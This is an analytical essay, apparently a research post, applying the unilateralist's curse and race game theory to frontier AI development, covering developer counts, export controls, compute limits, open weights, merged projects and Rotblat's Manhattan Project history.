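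Adding actors can raise or lower the chance of a harmful launch, depending on how they decide. If each actor follows its own estimate, going from five actors to twenty raises the chance from 57.8% to 96.8%. If actors are more careful and require stronger evidence as the group grows, the same increase cuts the chance by more than half. They can wait for strong evidence because a larger group is more likely to include someone who has it when a project is good.

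### What this would ask of real developers

Like the thresholds described earlier, such a strategy requires a developer to know how many others could build the system, how good their judgment is, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and that they are all reasoning in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this, partly because they have far less mental computing power than the theory's ideal reasoners.

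Some evidence suggests that people can manage part of it. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a task like a jury's. When conviction required a unanimous vote, many participants voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* adds that the theory predicted the groups' final decisions less well. It also cites a study of US federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well.

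But firms can learn from one auction to the next, whereas a developer deciding whether to build superintelligence may have no earlier attempts to learn from. People also often lack the skill this reasoning requires. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, find that people fail to see how two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. An actor in the group of fifteen has to recognise that fourteen silences, each almost meaningless alone, are together a serious warning.

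Communication would make this much easier. Duggan and Martinelli note that when each person's information is simply for or against, a group with a common goal can share all of it in a single non-binding straw vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which jurors who can communicate do best by voting honestly. The fifteen actors could then go ahead only if most of them had favourable impressions, without having to guess what anyone's silence meant.

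If actors can't communicate, one that ignores the theory can do a lot of damage. Suppose one of the fifteen acts on any favourable impression while the others, unaware of this, keep to their 15%. The chance of a harmful launch rises from 42.6% to 55.3%. If the others knew, they could safely leave the decision to that actor. Their own choices would matter only if it hadn't acted, which would mean its impression was unfavourable. That would cancel out a favourable impression of their own, so they would have no reason to step in. The chance of a harmful launch would then be 25%, lower than if all fifteen had followed the careful strategy. But this works only if the actor is as good a judge as everyone else. If it would go ahead whatever the evidence, the harmful project is certain to happen, even if no one else could build it.

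## How many independent actors are there, and can the number be cut?

The model's results depend heavily on the number of actors, so anyone applying it to AI has to count them. For frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), the count in late 2026 ranges from two to many millions, depending on what an actor has to be able to do.

Hundreds of AI start-ups have each raised at least $100 million, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, but OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score.

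A wider count includes everyone with enough computing power to compete with them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names five developers that probably have the most: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Anthropic probably had over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because Google and Meta also need chips for other work, such as choosing what people see in their feeds. Epoch AI knows too little about Microsoft's and Amazon's own models to say whether they belong on the list.

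All five are American. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists six leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. That makes eleven companies. In the model, going from two actors to eleven raises the chance that somebody starts a project with V* = −1 from 29.2% to 85.0%, so people can disagree about the danger just because they count different companies.

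All eleven companies are in the United States or China, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts far ahead of every other country. Each government can regulate the companies on its own territory, so the two acting together could restrain all eleven. The inevitability claim usually relies on the number of companies that could build advanced AI, but far fewer governments would have to agree to stop them.

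### How far behind the followers are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were closer in early 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

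In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a UK AI Security Institute estimate that two leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, nor does it suggest that the gap is about to close.

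China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a figure more favorable to China, a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. But a small difference in scores can take months to make up. For example, the four-month gap between open and closed models was only 8 points on Epoch AI's index, where leading models already scored about 150.

These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that include three of its own, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rival that matches the best public model may therefore be well behind the best one that exists.

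### Being first and catching up

A seven-month gap measures how long it takes to catch up with someone who has already succeeded. Reaching the same point without a leader to follow could take much longer.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe several ways that followers learn from leaders. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. Developers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns in which DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

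A follower can also learn just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, and said little about how it had built it. Researchers had long suspected that this approach would bring new abilities, but nobody had shown that it worked on a large scale. After o1's release, OpenAI's competitors knew where to put their effort, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

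If the leaders stopped, their followers would have no new results to aim at and no better models to distil. They might still build advanced AI, since Chinese developers do original research too, but the seven-month gap would be a poor predictor of when. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster the United States develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it as well. This supports the suggestion from the earlier exchange with Carl Shulman that a country that has been copying the leader may slow down when the leader does.

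Amodei's claim that other companies would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" therefore depends on which companies stop. The claim holds up well if only Anthropic stops, because OpenAI is level with Anthropic. If all five American companies stopped, it would be true only if Chinese developers made the next discoveries themselves, with far fewer chips.

### What makes the number grow

At first only the leading companies have a new ability, but it quickly becomes cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model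 first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early fall is so steep because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors offer it too.

This is the cost of using a model, not of training one. As it falls, many more people can use an existing ability, for good or harm, but the number who could build something more capable grows much less. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leaders less than it appears, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

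People can also run capable models at home. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a generation halves with each generation. The leading developers have usually moved on by the time open models catch up, so the trend shows how fast an ability spreads but is little help in predicting who will develop the next one.

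The cost of training is falling more slowly, though still fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, compares three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Epoch AI found that it halves about every eight months, and Amodei guessed in 2025 that it falls about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) puts the gain at about threefold a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

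In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many needed far fewer and that people tend to overestimate the computing power required.

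A training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days, if developers achieve 40% of each chip's peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. That is less than 2% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At $3 an hour for each chip, the run would cost about $200 million, which many large companies and most governments could afford. If methods keep improving threefold a year, about 360 chips would be enough for the same result four years later.

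### What keeps the number small

A company with $200 million still can't simply join the frontier, because the final training run is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of a frontier developer's computing power goes to serving customers and running experiments to find out which training run is worth doing. Followers can skip many of those experiments if the results leak, which is another reason following is so much cheaper than leading.

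A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. By Stewart's figures, the six Chinese developers have a combined AI revenue of about $11 billion a year, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, the six developers' AI revenue would take more than three years to match the price of one such data centre, although Alibaba and ByteDance also have other large businesses. Chips are another constraint. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

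Skilled people are scarce too. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and tried to recruit some of them himself.

The number of leaders could shrink without government action. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share was growing. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. They would then be using about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips, and the industry's spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

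### Shared suppliers, staff and ideas

The eleven companies are not fully independent of one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing power from Amazon and Google. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A company that rents its chips isn't fully an actor in the model's sense, because it can't go ahead if the owners refuse. A few suppliers could therefore stop several developers at once, though they earn a great deal from renting to them.

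Shared staff and ideas affect the developers' judgments more directly. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI before founding xAI. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, later worked at Anthropic and then Thinking Machines. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while developing models of their own.

Amodei describes how ideas spread between companies through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He presents this as a good influence, and it may well be one, but a mistaken belief that some safety method works could spread the same way, and several developers would then make the same error.

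### Who becomes a developer

The people who founded AI companies are probably more optimistic than other well-informed people. This self-selection would bias a vote among developers, and it also affects how likely they are to go ahead.

Amodei's account of his own decision complicates this a little. He writes that early in his career he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all." He took the risks seriously but concluded that they depended heavily on the choices of the people building AI, and that the right choices could make the risks very small. Someone who thought equally hard about the dangers but doubted that developers could control them would have had little reason to start Anthropic. If other founders reasoned similarly, the selection favours people who think they can manage the risk, including some who are very worried about it. A survey of founders and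 of people who decided against starting an AI company would be better evidence than one man's recollection.

Correlation and selection have opposite effects in the model. When actors' errors are correlated, they behave like a smaller group, so somebody is less likely to start a harmful project. Selection raises each actor's own chance of going ahead. If selection makes every actor overrate the project by an extra amount b, the chance that any one of them misjudges it becomes

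p = 1 − F(−V* − b)

The table shows the chance that at least one of five actors starts a project with V* = −1. In the last column, each actor overrates the project's value by half the size of a typical error (b = 0.5).

| Correlation between errors | No selection | Optimistic by half a typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 84.2% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 64.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% |

Even this modest optimism more than cancels the effect of a correlation of 0.5, since 64.5% is higher than the 57.8% for five independent actors without the optimism. Nobody knows the size of either effect for AI developers, and they may all think alike because they are all optimists, so their thinking alike is not enough to show that the curse is weak.

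Counting only the existing developers can also understate the number of relevant actors, because of how those developers were selected. Suppose that twenty groups could have become frontier developers, and only the five most optimistic did. If they keep their original opinions, the highest of their five estimates is also the highest of all twenty. The chance that at least one starts the harmful project is then 96.8%, the same as if all twenty had become developers. If the five had been chosen at random, the chance would be 57.8%.

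If the most cautious developer drops out because it is cautious, the danger hardly changes, because the most optimistic one is still there. A policy that reduces the number of actors works best when it removes optimists, or at least removes developers regardless of how cautious they are.

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In November 2026 Amodei called for "holding the line" on these controls while seeking to cooperate with China on safety.

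The best argument for the controls is that chipmaking leaks much less than software. Arbel and Tokson think most leads in AI are temporary, but they name extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the finest circuits, as an exception. Its leaders have stayed ahead for decades because it takes enormous investment, industrial capacity and practical knowledge that nobody can learn from a paper. The controls also remove developers by nationality, whatever those developers think about the risks. If the controls kept all six Chinese companies away from the frontier, the number of actors would fall from eleven to five, and the chance of a launch in the model would fall from 85.0% to 57.8%.

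The controls delay Chinese developers but don't keep them out. China's trade records show $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, but Malaysia's records show only $0.6 billion worth going to China. Epoch AI's economists consider the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

Better methods also make up for missing chips. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer with 7% of a rival's computing power could match that rival's current results in about two and a half years. The rival would have advanced by then, so the controls may preserve a lead for much longer than they delay any particular ability. Scarcity also gives Chinese developers a strong reason to find efficient methods, which others can then copy.

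Export controls don't reduce the number of American developers. If they succeeded completely, only a few companies in one country would have the technology, and people elsewhere would have to trust those companies' judgment.

### Limits on computing power

A limit on large training runs could restrain developers in every country that adopted it. The largest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide, and inspectors would have only a few sites to watch. Inspectors could count the chips at these sites, which is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous before it exists.

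Choosing the limit is difficult. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A ban set at that level would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Regulators could set a lower limit, but they would have to cut it to about a third every year to keep blocking the same abilities, and it would gradually cover universities and ordinary businesses. A fixed limit would let more developers catch up with the leaders over time, so more actors would be able to take the next dangerous step.

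Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from large amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and learns from the results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which performed almost identically after pretraining, but whose final versions scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might bring safety problems of its own. A limit would therefore have to cover all the computing power that goes into a model.

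Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting what developers do with their chips, which avoids some of these problems. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. Each company could use only a small share of its computing power to make AI more capable, with the rest going to customers, safety research and other uses. In their example disclosure, a company starts out using 64% to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the start of extremely fast AI self-improvement by a year.

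Larsen and Dean's proposal slows the existing developers without reducing their number. It also fits the evidence on costs better than a limit on single training runs does, because experiments take so much of the leading developers' computing power. But Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent disaster, and they would use it to put stronger rules in place.

### Keeping models closed

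A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can never take them back. Anyone can then remove the model's safeguards or build on it, as DeepSeek built on Llama. Developers that keep their weights private can still withdraw a model after discovering a danger, and fewer people can adapt it.

Publishing weights is itself a case of the unilateralist's curse. If ten of the eleven companies kept their models closed because they thought them too dangerous to release, the eleventh could still publish a similar one. A rule that binds only American companies would not cover the Chinese developers, who release many of the best open models.

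Even closed models can be copied or stolen. Distillation needs only access to a model's answers, and Arbel and Tokson describe AI companies' security as often inadequate against skilled government hackers. If everyone kept their weights closed, the seven-month lead might grow somewhat, but it wouldn't become permanent. Outside researchers would also find it harder to examine the models for faults, and everyone else would depend on a handful of companies for access.

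Open weights matter less for who builds superintelligence first. Someone who downloads a model gets its current abilities, but still needs chips, money and skilled researchers to build a more advanced one. The case for closed weights is therefore strongest for dangers that come from wide use, such as AI that helps people design biological weapons.

### One project instead of many

The most direct way to reduce the number of actors is to merge them. In the model, merging five companies into one project that makes a single decision would cut the chance of a harmful launch from 57.8% to 15.9%. The merged project would have no domestic rivals rushing it, and all the companies' safety researchers could work on the same system. It could also use the country's entire lead for precautions.

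Those figures assume that the person in charge judges the project as well as anyone else and is no more optimistic. If the most enthusiastic of the five heads ends up running the merged project and keeps the same opinion, the chance is still 57.8%. A government that created the project to beat another country would have reason to choose someone like that. A leader chosen another way could still share the field's general optimism, and one who overrated the project by the size of a typical error would start it half the time.

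A single project also misses more opportunities. One unbiased actor turns down a good opportunity (V* = +1) 15.9% of the time, whereas five separate actors almost never all turn it down. And whoever controlled the only frontier AI would hold extraordinary power over everyone else, with no competitor to expose their mistakes or offer people an alternative.

Merging within each country would leave two national projects, and with two actors the chance of a harmful launch is 29.2%. Arbel and Tokson also warn that if one country seemed about to build a weapon that could neutralise its rival's defences, the rival might decide that attacking first was safer than waiting. A single international project would avoid this, but the two governments would have to trust each other enough to share their most valuable technology.

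A merged project could be much safer than one that relies on a single person's judgment if it kept some of the separate companies' independence. Five reviewers judging independently and deciding by majority vote would approve the harmful project only 3.1% of the time. They would need the power to stop it, and at least some should come from outside the companies that wanted to build it, or the reviewers would share the optimism that brought those companies into the field.

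## Do developers disagree about the risk, or about who should win?

Independent reviewers can correct one another's honest mistakes about whether a project is safe, but they can do much less about developers who already agree it is dangerous and build it anyway because they fear a rival will succeed.

Bostrom and colleagues do not model developers who care who wins. They assume that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, and they stress that the risk they describe is "not caused by self-interest". The usual argument for building AI rests on the assumption that it matters a great deal who builds it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's version of it: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

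In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei gives more detailed reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. He expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoided the risks, he writes, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

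Evidence could settle the claim about safety, and China's government has reason to care about the answer because an AI that escaped control would endanger China too. The fear of domination is different because an official in Beijing could agree with Amodei about what AI would do for China's army and want AI for that reason. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it, because Amodei doesn't specify which abilities China would lead in, for how long, or how a better model would turn into military power.

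### Building to stop a rival

Suppose a developer scores the outcome as 0 if nobody builds a system, −1 if the developer builds it, and −3 if only its rival does. Building gives −1 for certain. If the developer holds back and the rival goes ahead with probability q, it can expect −3q. Building is therefore the better choice when

−1 > −3q, or q > 1/3

A rival with the same preferences reasons the same way. If each thinks the other is more than one-third likely to build, both build, though both would prefer that neither did. Pooling their estimates of the project's value would not change either decision, because neither has mistaken a harmful project for a good one.

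The example assumes that a developer who builds gets −1 even if its rival builds too. If each instead had an even chance of finishing first when both built, the developer should build only if the rival is at least 50% likely to build. The threshold also depends on how much worse the rival's system would be. If that system would score −1.1 instead of −3, the threshold would be 91% under the original assumption.

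The many-actors premise matters here too, because any one of the rivals could produce the bad outcome. With four rivals acting independently, the developer should build if each rival is more than 9.6% likely to go ahead. With ten rivals, the number each of the eleven frontier companies faces, the threshold falls to 4%.

Rivalry can also result from other people's honest mistakes. If three rivals each have a 15.9% chance of misjudging the project, as in the earlier examples, there is a 40.4% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. That is above one third, so a developer who correctly judges the project to be harmful would still build it, because a rival might misjudge it and go ahead.

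The two developers agree about the project, but each thinks its own system would do less harm than the other's. If the scores measure what is good for everyone, at least one of them is wrong. But both can be right if each country scores the outcome by its own interests, since the United States would lose more from a Chinese victory and China would lose more from an American one.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models countries that have the same information and the same view of the risks. Two such countries can still race when neither can gain by slowing down alone but both would gain by slowing down together. If they think the downsides of a fast race outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still race.

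### When two states would do better to pause

Roussel and colleagues work out when a moratorium would serve the interests of two rival states. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Their decisions depend on four variables:

- *The capability gap*, or how far one state is ahead.
- *The winner's advantage*, which runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
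- *The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. A cost of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as winning is good.
- *Technological uncertainty*. The less anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence, the less a lead guarantees victory.

Roussel and colleagues assume in their model that a state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins by racing and no chance if it wins after pausing. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those answers don't measure how much danger racing adds compared with pausing, which is what the 15% represents in the model.

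Racing is riskier but gives a state more speed. In the main version of the model, two equally capable states each win half the time if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time.

The model has four possible "worlds":

- *Safe Harmony.* Losing control would be so costly that both states pause.
- *Preemption.* Both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
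- *Trust.* Each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- *Subversion.* The leading state pauses, but the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The −1, −3, 0 example belongs to the Trust world. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes the race between states in the same way. In the Trust world, a state that is certain the other will pause does better by pausing too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still do better by racing.

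The table applies Roussel and colleagues' equations to two equally capable states. When the cost is between the two values in a row, the states can settle into either a race or a pause, depending on what each expects the other to do.

| Version of the model | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Main version (winner takes all, low uncertainty) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
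| Twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the main version, a government should pause whatever its rival does if it thinks losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction would probably put that ratio far higher than nine. So even between rivals, a disagreement about the danger can decide whether they race.

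The last row results from the model's assumption that a state which takes more risk moves faster. A 30% risk therefore makes it much harder for one state to pause alone, even though the greater danger of cheating makes it easier for both states to keep to a pause.

A clear lead can remove the need for trust. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It has so little to gain from racing that it pauses once the cost is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. The rival keeps racing until the cost reaches 3.6, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above 3.6, both pause, whereas two equal states facing a cost of 5 would still have to trust each other.

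Governments may also overestimate the winner's advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. It also cites writers who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would itself make the race more dangerous. Rivals might attack to stop a project that threatened their survival. Superintelligence would also be decisive only if it improved extremely fast, and people would be most likely to lose control of it then. If they are right, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control tend to rise together, whereas Roussel and colleagues vary them separately.

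Roussel and colleagues admit that their model makes several other simplifications. It has only two states, and adding more would probably make a pause harder to sustain. Each state chooses only once and can't continue at a slower, safer pace. The race ends when one state succeeds. Each state knows how far ahead or behind it is and acts as a single decision-maker, although real leaders also have to consider elections.

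The model also treats the cost of losing control as a fixed fact, so neither state can misjudge it. Yet Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly perceive the danger. They point to open letters by researchers, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is reasonable evidence of American opinion, but weak evidence of how China's government weighs the danger.

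The model also favours the pause by assuming that pausing removes all the risk and still lets one of the states win safely. If years of safety research might fail, or if a moratorium meant giving up superintelligence for good, states would have less reason to agree to one.

### When fear of disaster speeds up the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are already racing, and the first to deploy its AI takes the whole prize, V. The AI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players suffer the same damage, D. Deploying costs I. The expected results are:

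Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the other deploy: −(1 − π)D

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each player 100. Deploying first is then better than letting the rival deploy if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where both players rush to deploy at an expected loss. If a disaster would instead cost each player 200, the region widens to between 12.5 and 62.5.

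Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, where a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In Tan's AI race, a player that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival's system fails.

A player will deploy for a smaller prize if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it believes that its own AI is 80% likely to be safe but its rival's only 75%, and the damage is 100, it will deploy for a prize of 6.25, half the earlier minimum. With damage of 200, it will deploy for no prize at all, just to keep the rival from going first. Tan uses the term "Saviour's Trap" for this situation, in which a developer moves faster the more it fears disaster.

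The trap only works if each player is certain that the other will deploy if it doesn't. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race has already begun. If the rival were only 50% likely to deploy, half of the risk a player took by going first would be unnecessary, and the damage would no longer cancel out. In the example with equal safety, the minimum prize would rise from 12.5 to 25, or to 37.5 if the damage also doubled.

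Greater fear leads a player who thinks itself safer to deploy sooner only if the probability that the rival deploys is higher than the player's own risk divided by the rival's risk. If the player's risk is 20% and the rival's is 25%, the threshold is 80%. In the −1, −3, 0 example, the threshold is one third because the rival's system is three times as harmful as the player's.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, and that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it changed the rewards. Both conclusions assume that rivals will continue regardless. But an accident could slow the race by giving each developer reason to expect the others to stop. In September 2026, after a series of incidents, the leading laboratories called for a slower pace. This is only weak evidence that accidents can have that effect, because endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying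 one out.

### Whether the Saviour's Trap is the unilateralist's curse

Tan presents the Saviour's Trap as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. The two are similar in that well-meaning actors can go ahead without the others' consent, and the result is worse than if they had decided together.

But a larger harm has opposite effects in the two models. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, it makes a launch less likely because it is harder to overlook, and whoever is least worried about the project decides whether it goes ahead. In the Saviour's Trap, a larger harm makes developers more eager to go first, and Tan's race favours whoever is most worried about other developers' projects.

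The number of actors also matters differently. The curse grows as more people become able to act, whereas Tan's damage term cancels even with just two players, and he argues that it would also cancel with more. He therefore describes a rivalry that overconfidence makes worse, and his formula leaves out the mechanism that gives the curse its name.

That mechanism could still explain where the overconfidence comes from. Suppose five equally safe developers each compare their own safety with the others', and their errors are independent and equally likely to be in their own favor or against it. The chance that at least one wrongly thinks itself safer is 96.9%. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified speed by claiming a superior approach to safety, though at most one of their three companies can be the safest.

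### Rotblat's mistake about Germany

The physicist Joseph Rotblat foresaw the atomic bomb in 1939 and never thought it was a good idea. He tried to put it out of his mind, but he feared that "someone would put the idea into practice" (1985, quoted in The Independent). In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he was thinking of German scientists, because they had done much of the work that led to splitting the atom.

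That August Rotblat took his calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with them. He said he would not work on such a weapon himself, but he refused to decide for Rotblat. Then Germany overran Poland. Rotblat reasoned that if Hitler had the bomb, only the threat of retaliation could keep him from using it, so Britain needed one too.

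Rotblat's choice resembles the −1, −3, 0 example. A bomb was bad in anyone's hands and far worse in Hitler's alone, so the right choice depended on how likely Germany was to build one. In his 2001 article *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat writes that the German project never really got started and that Germany had practically abandoned it as early as 1942. He could not have known this in 1939, and his fear was reasonable given what he knew. He learned the truth only in October 1944, when James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him what the intelligence services had found. He left the Manhattan Project within months.

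Bostrom and colleagues credit Rotblat with setting off the British atomic bomb project, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* suggests he played a smaller part. Two other refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, were working on the same question without his knowledge, and in a 1940 memorandum they concluded that a bomb was probably possible. Britain would probably have pursued one even if Rotblat had kept quiet. He was right that someone else would take up the idea, but the people who did so successfully were on his own side.

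The news about Germany changed Rotblat's mind but did not stop the project. By then, he recalls, some of his colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others hoped it would end the war with Japan. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, had told Rotblat and the Chadwicks over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Reliable information about a rival is most useful before the people working on a project have other reasons to continue.

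### Which remedy fits

A developer who would build even if nobody else could must think the project is worthwhile. If that belief is wrong, the remedy is to pool judgments, such as through a shared assessment or a vote among independent reviewers. A developer who would stop if its rivals stopped needs to know what they are doing. In the −1, −3, 0 example, inspections that lowered the rival's chance of going ahead from 60% to 20% would make holding back the better choice.

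Changing the payoffs can achieve the same thing. If the two developers agreed to share the benefits, so that a rival's success scored −1.25 instead of −3, each would hold back unless it thought the other was more than 80% likely to build. Penalties for building would also raise the threshold. They become essential if a developer expects to gain from building alone, say +1 instead of −1, because it would then build even if inspectors proved that its rival had stopped.

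Tan proposes two changes of this kind. The first would make developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To cancel the incentive to rush, the deposit would have to be twice the damage to each player. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second would guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example with damage of 100, a 40% share would be enough to make the players wait as long as is best for them jointly.

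Inspections can backfire late in a race. Tan warns that a country may rush out an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is about to succeed. He recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, so that coming second is less frightening. Inspectors might also be able to confirm that nobody is building advanced AI while keeping each side's progress secret.

Pooled judgment can also help when developers compete because they are mistaken about who is safer. Suppose each developer believes that its own system would score −1 and its rival's −3, but the truth is −2 for both. If independent assessors examined both systems and convinced the developers of this, neither would have a reason to go first, since building would guarantee the result it was meant to prevent.

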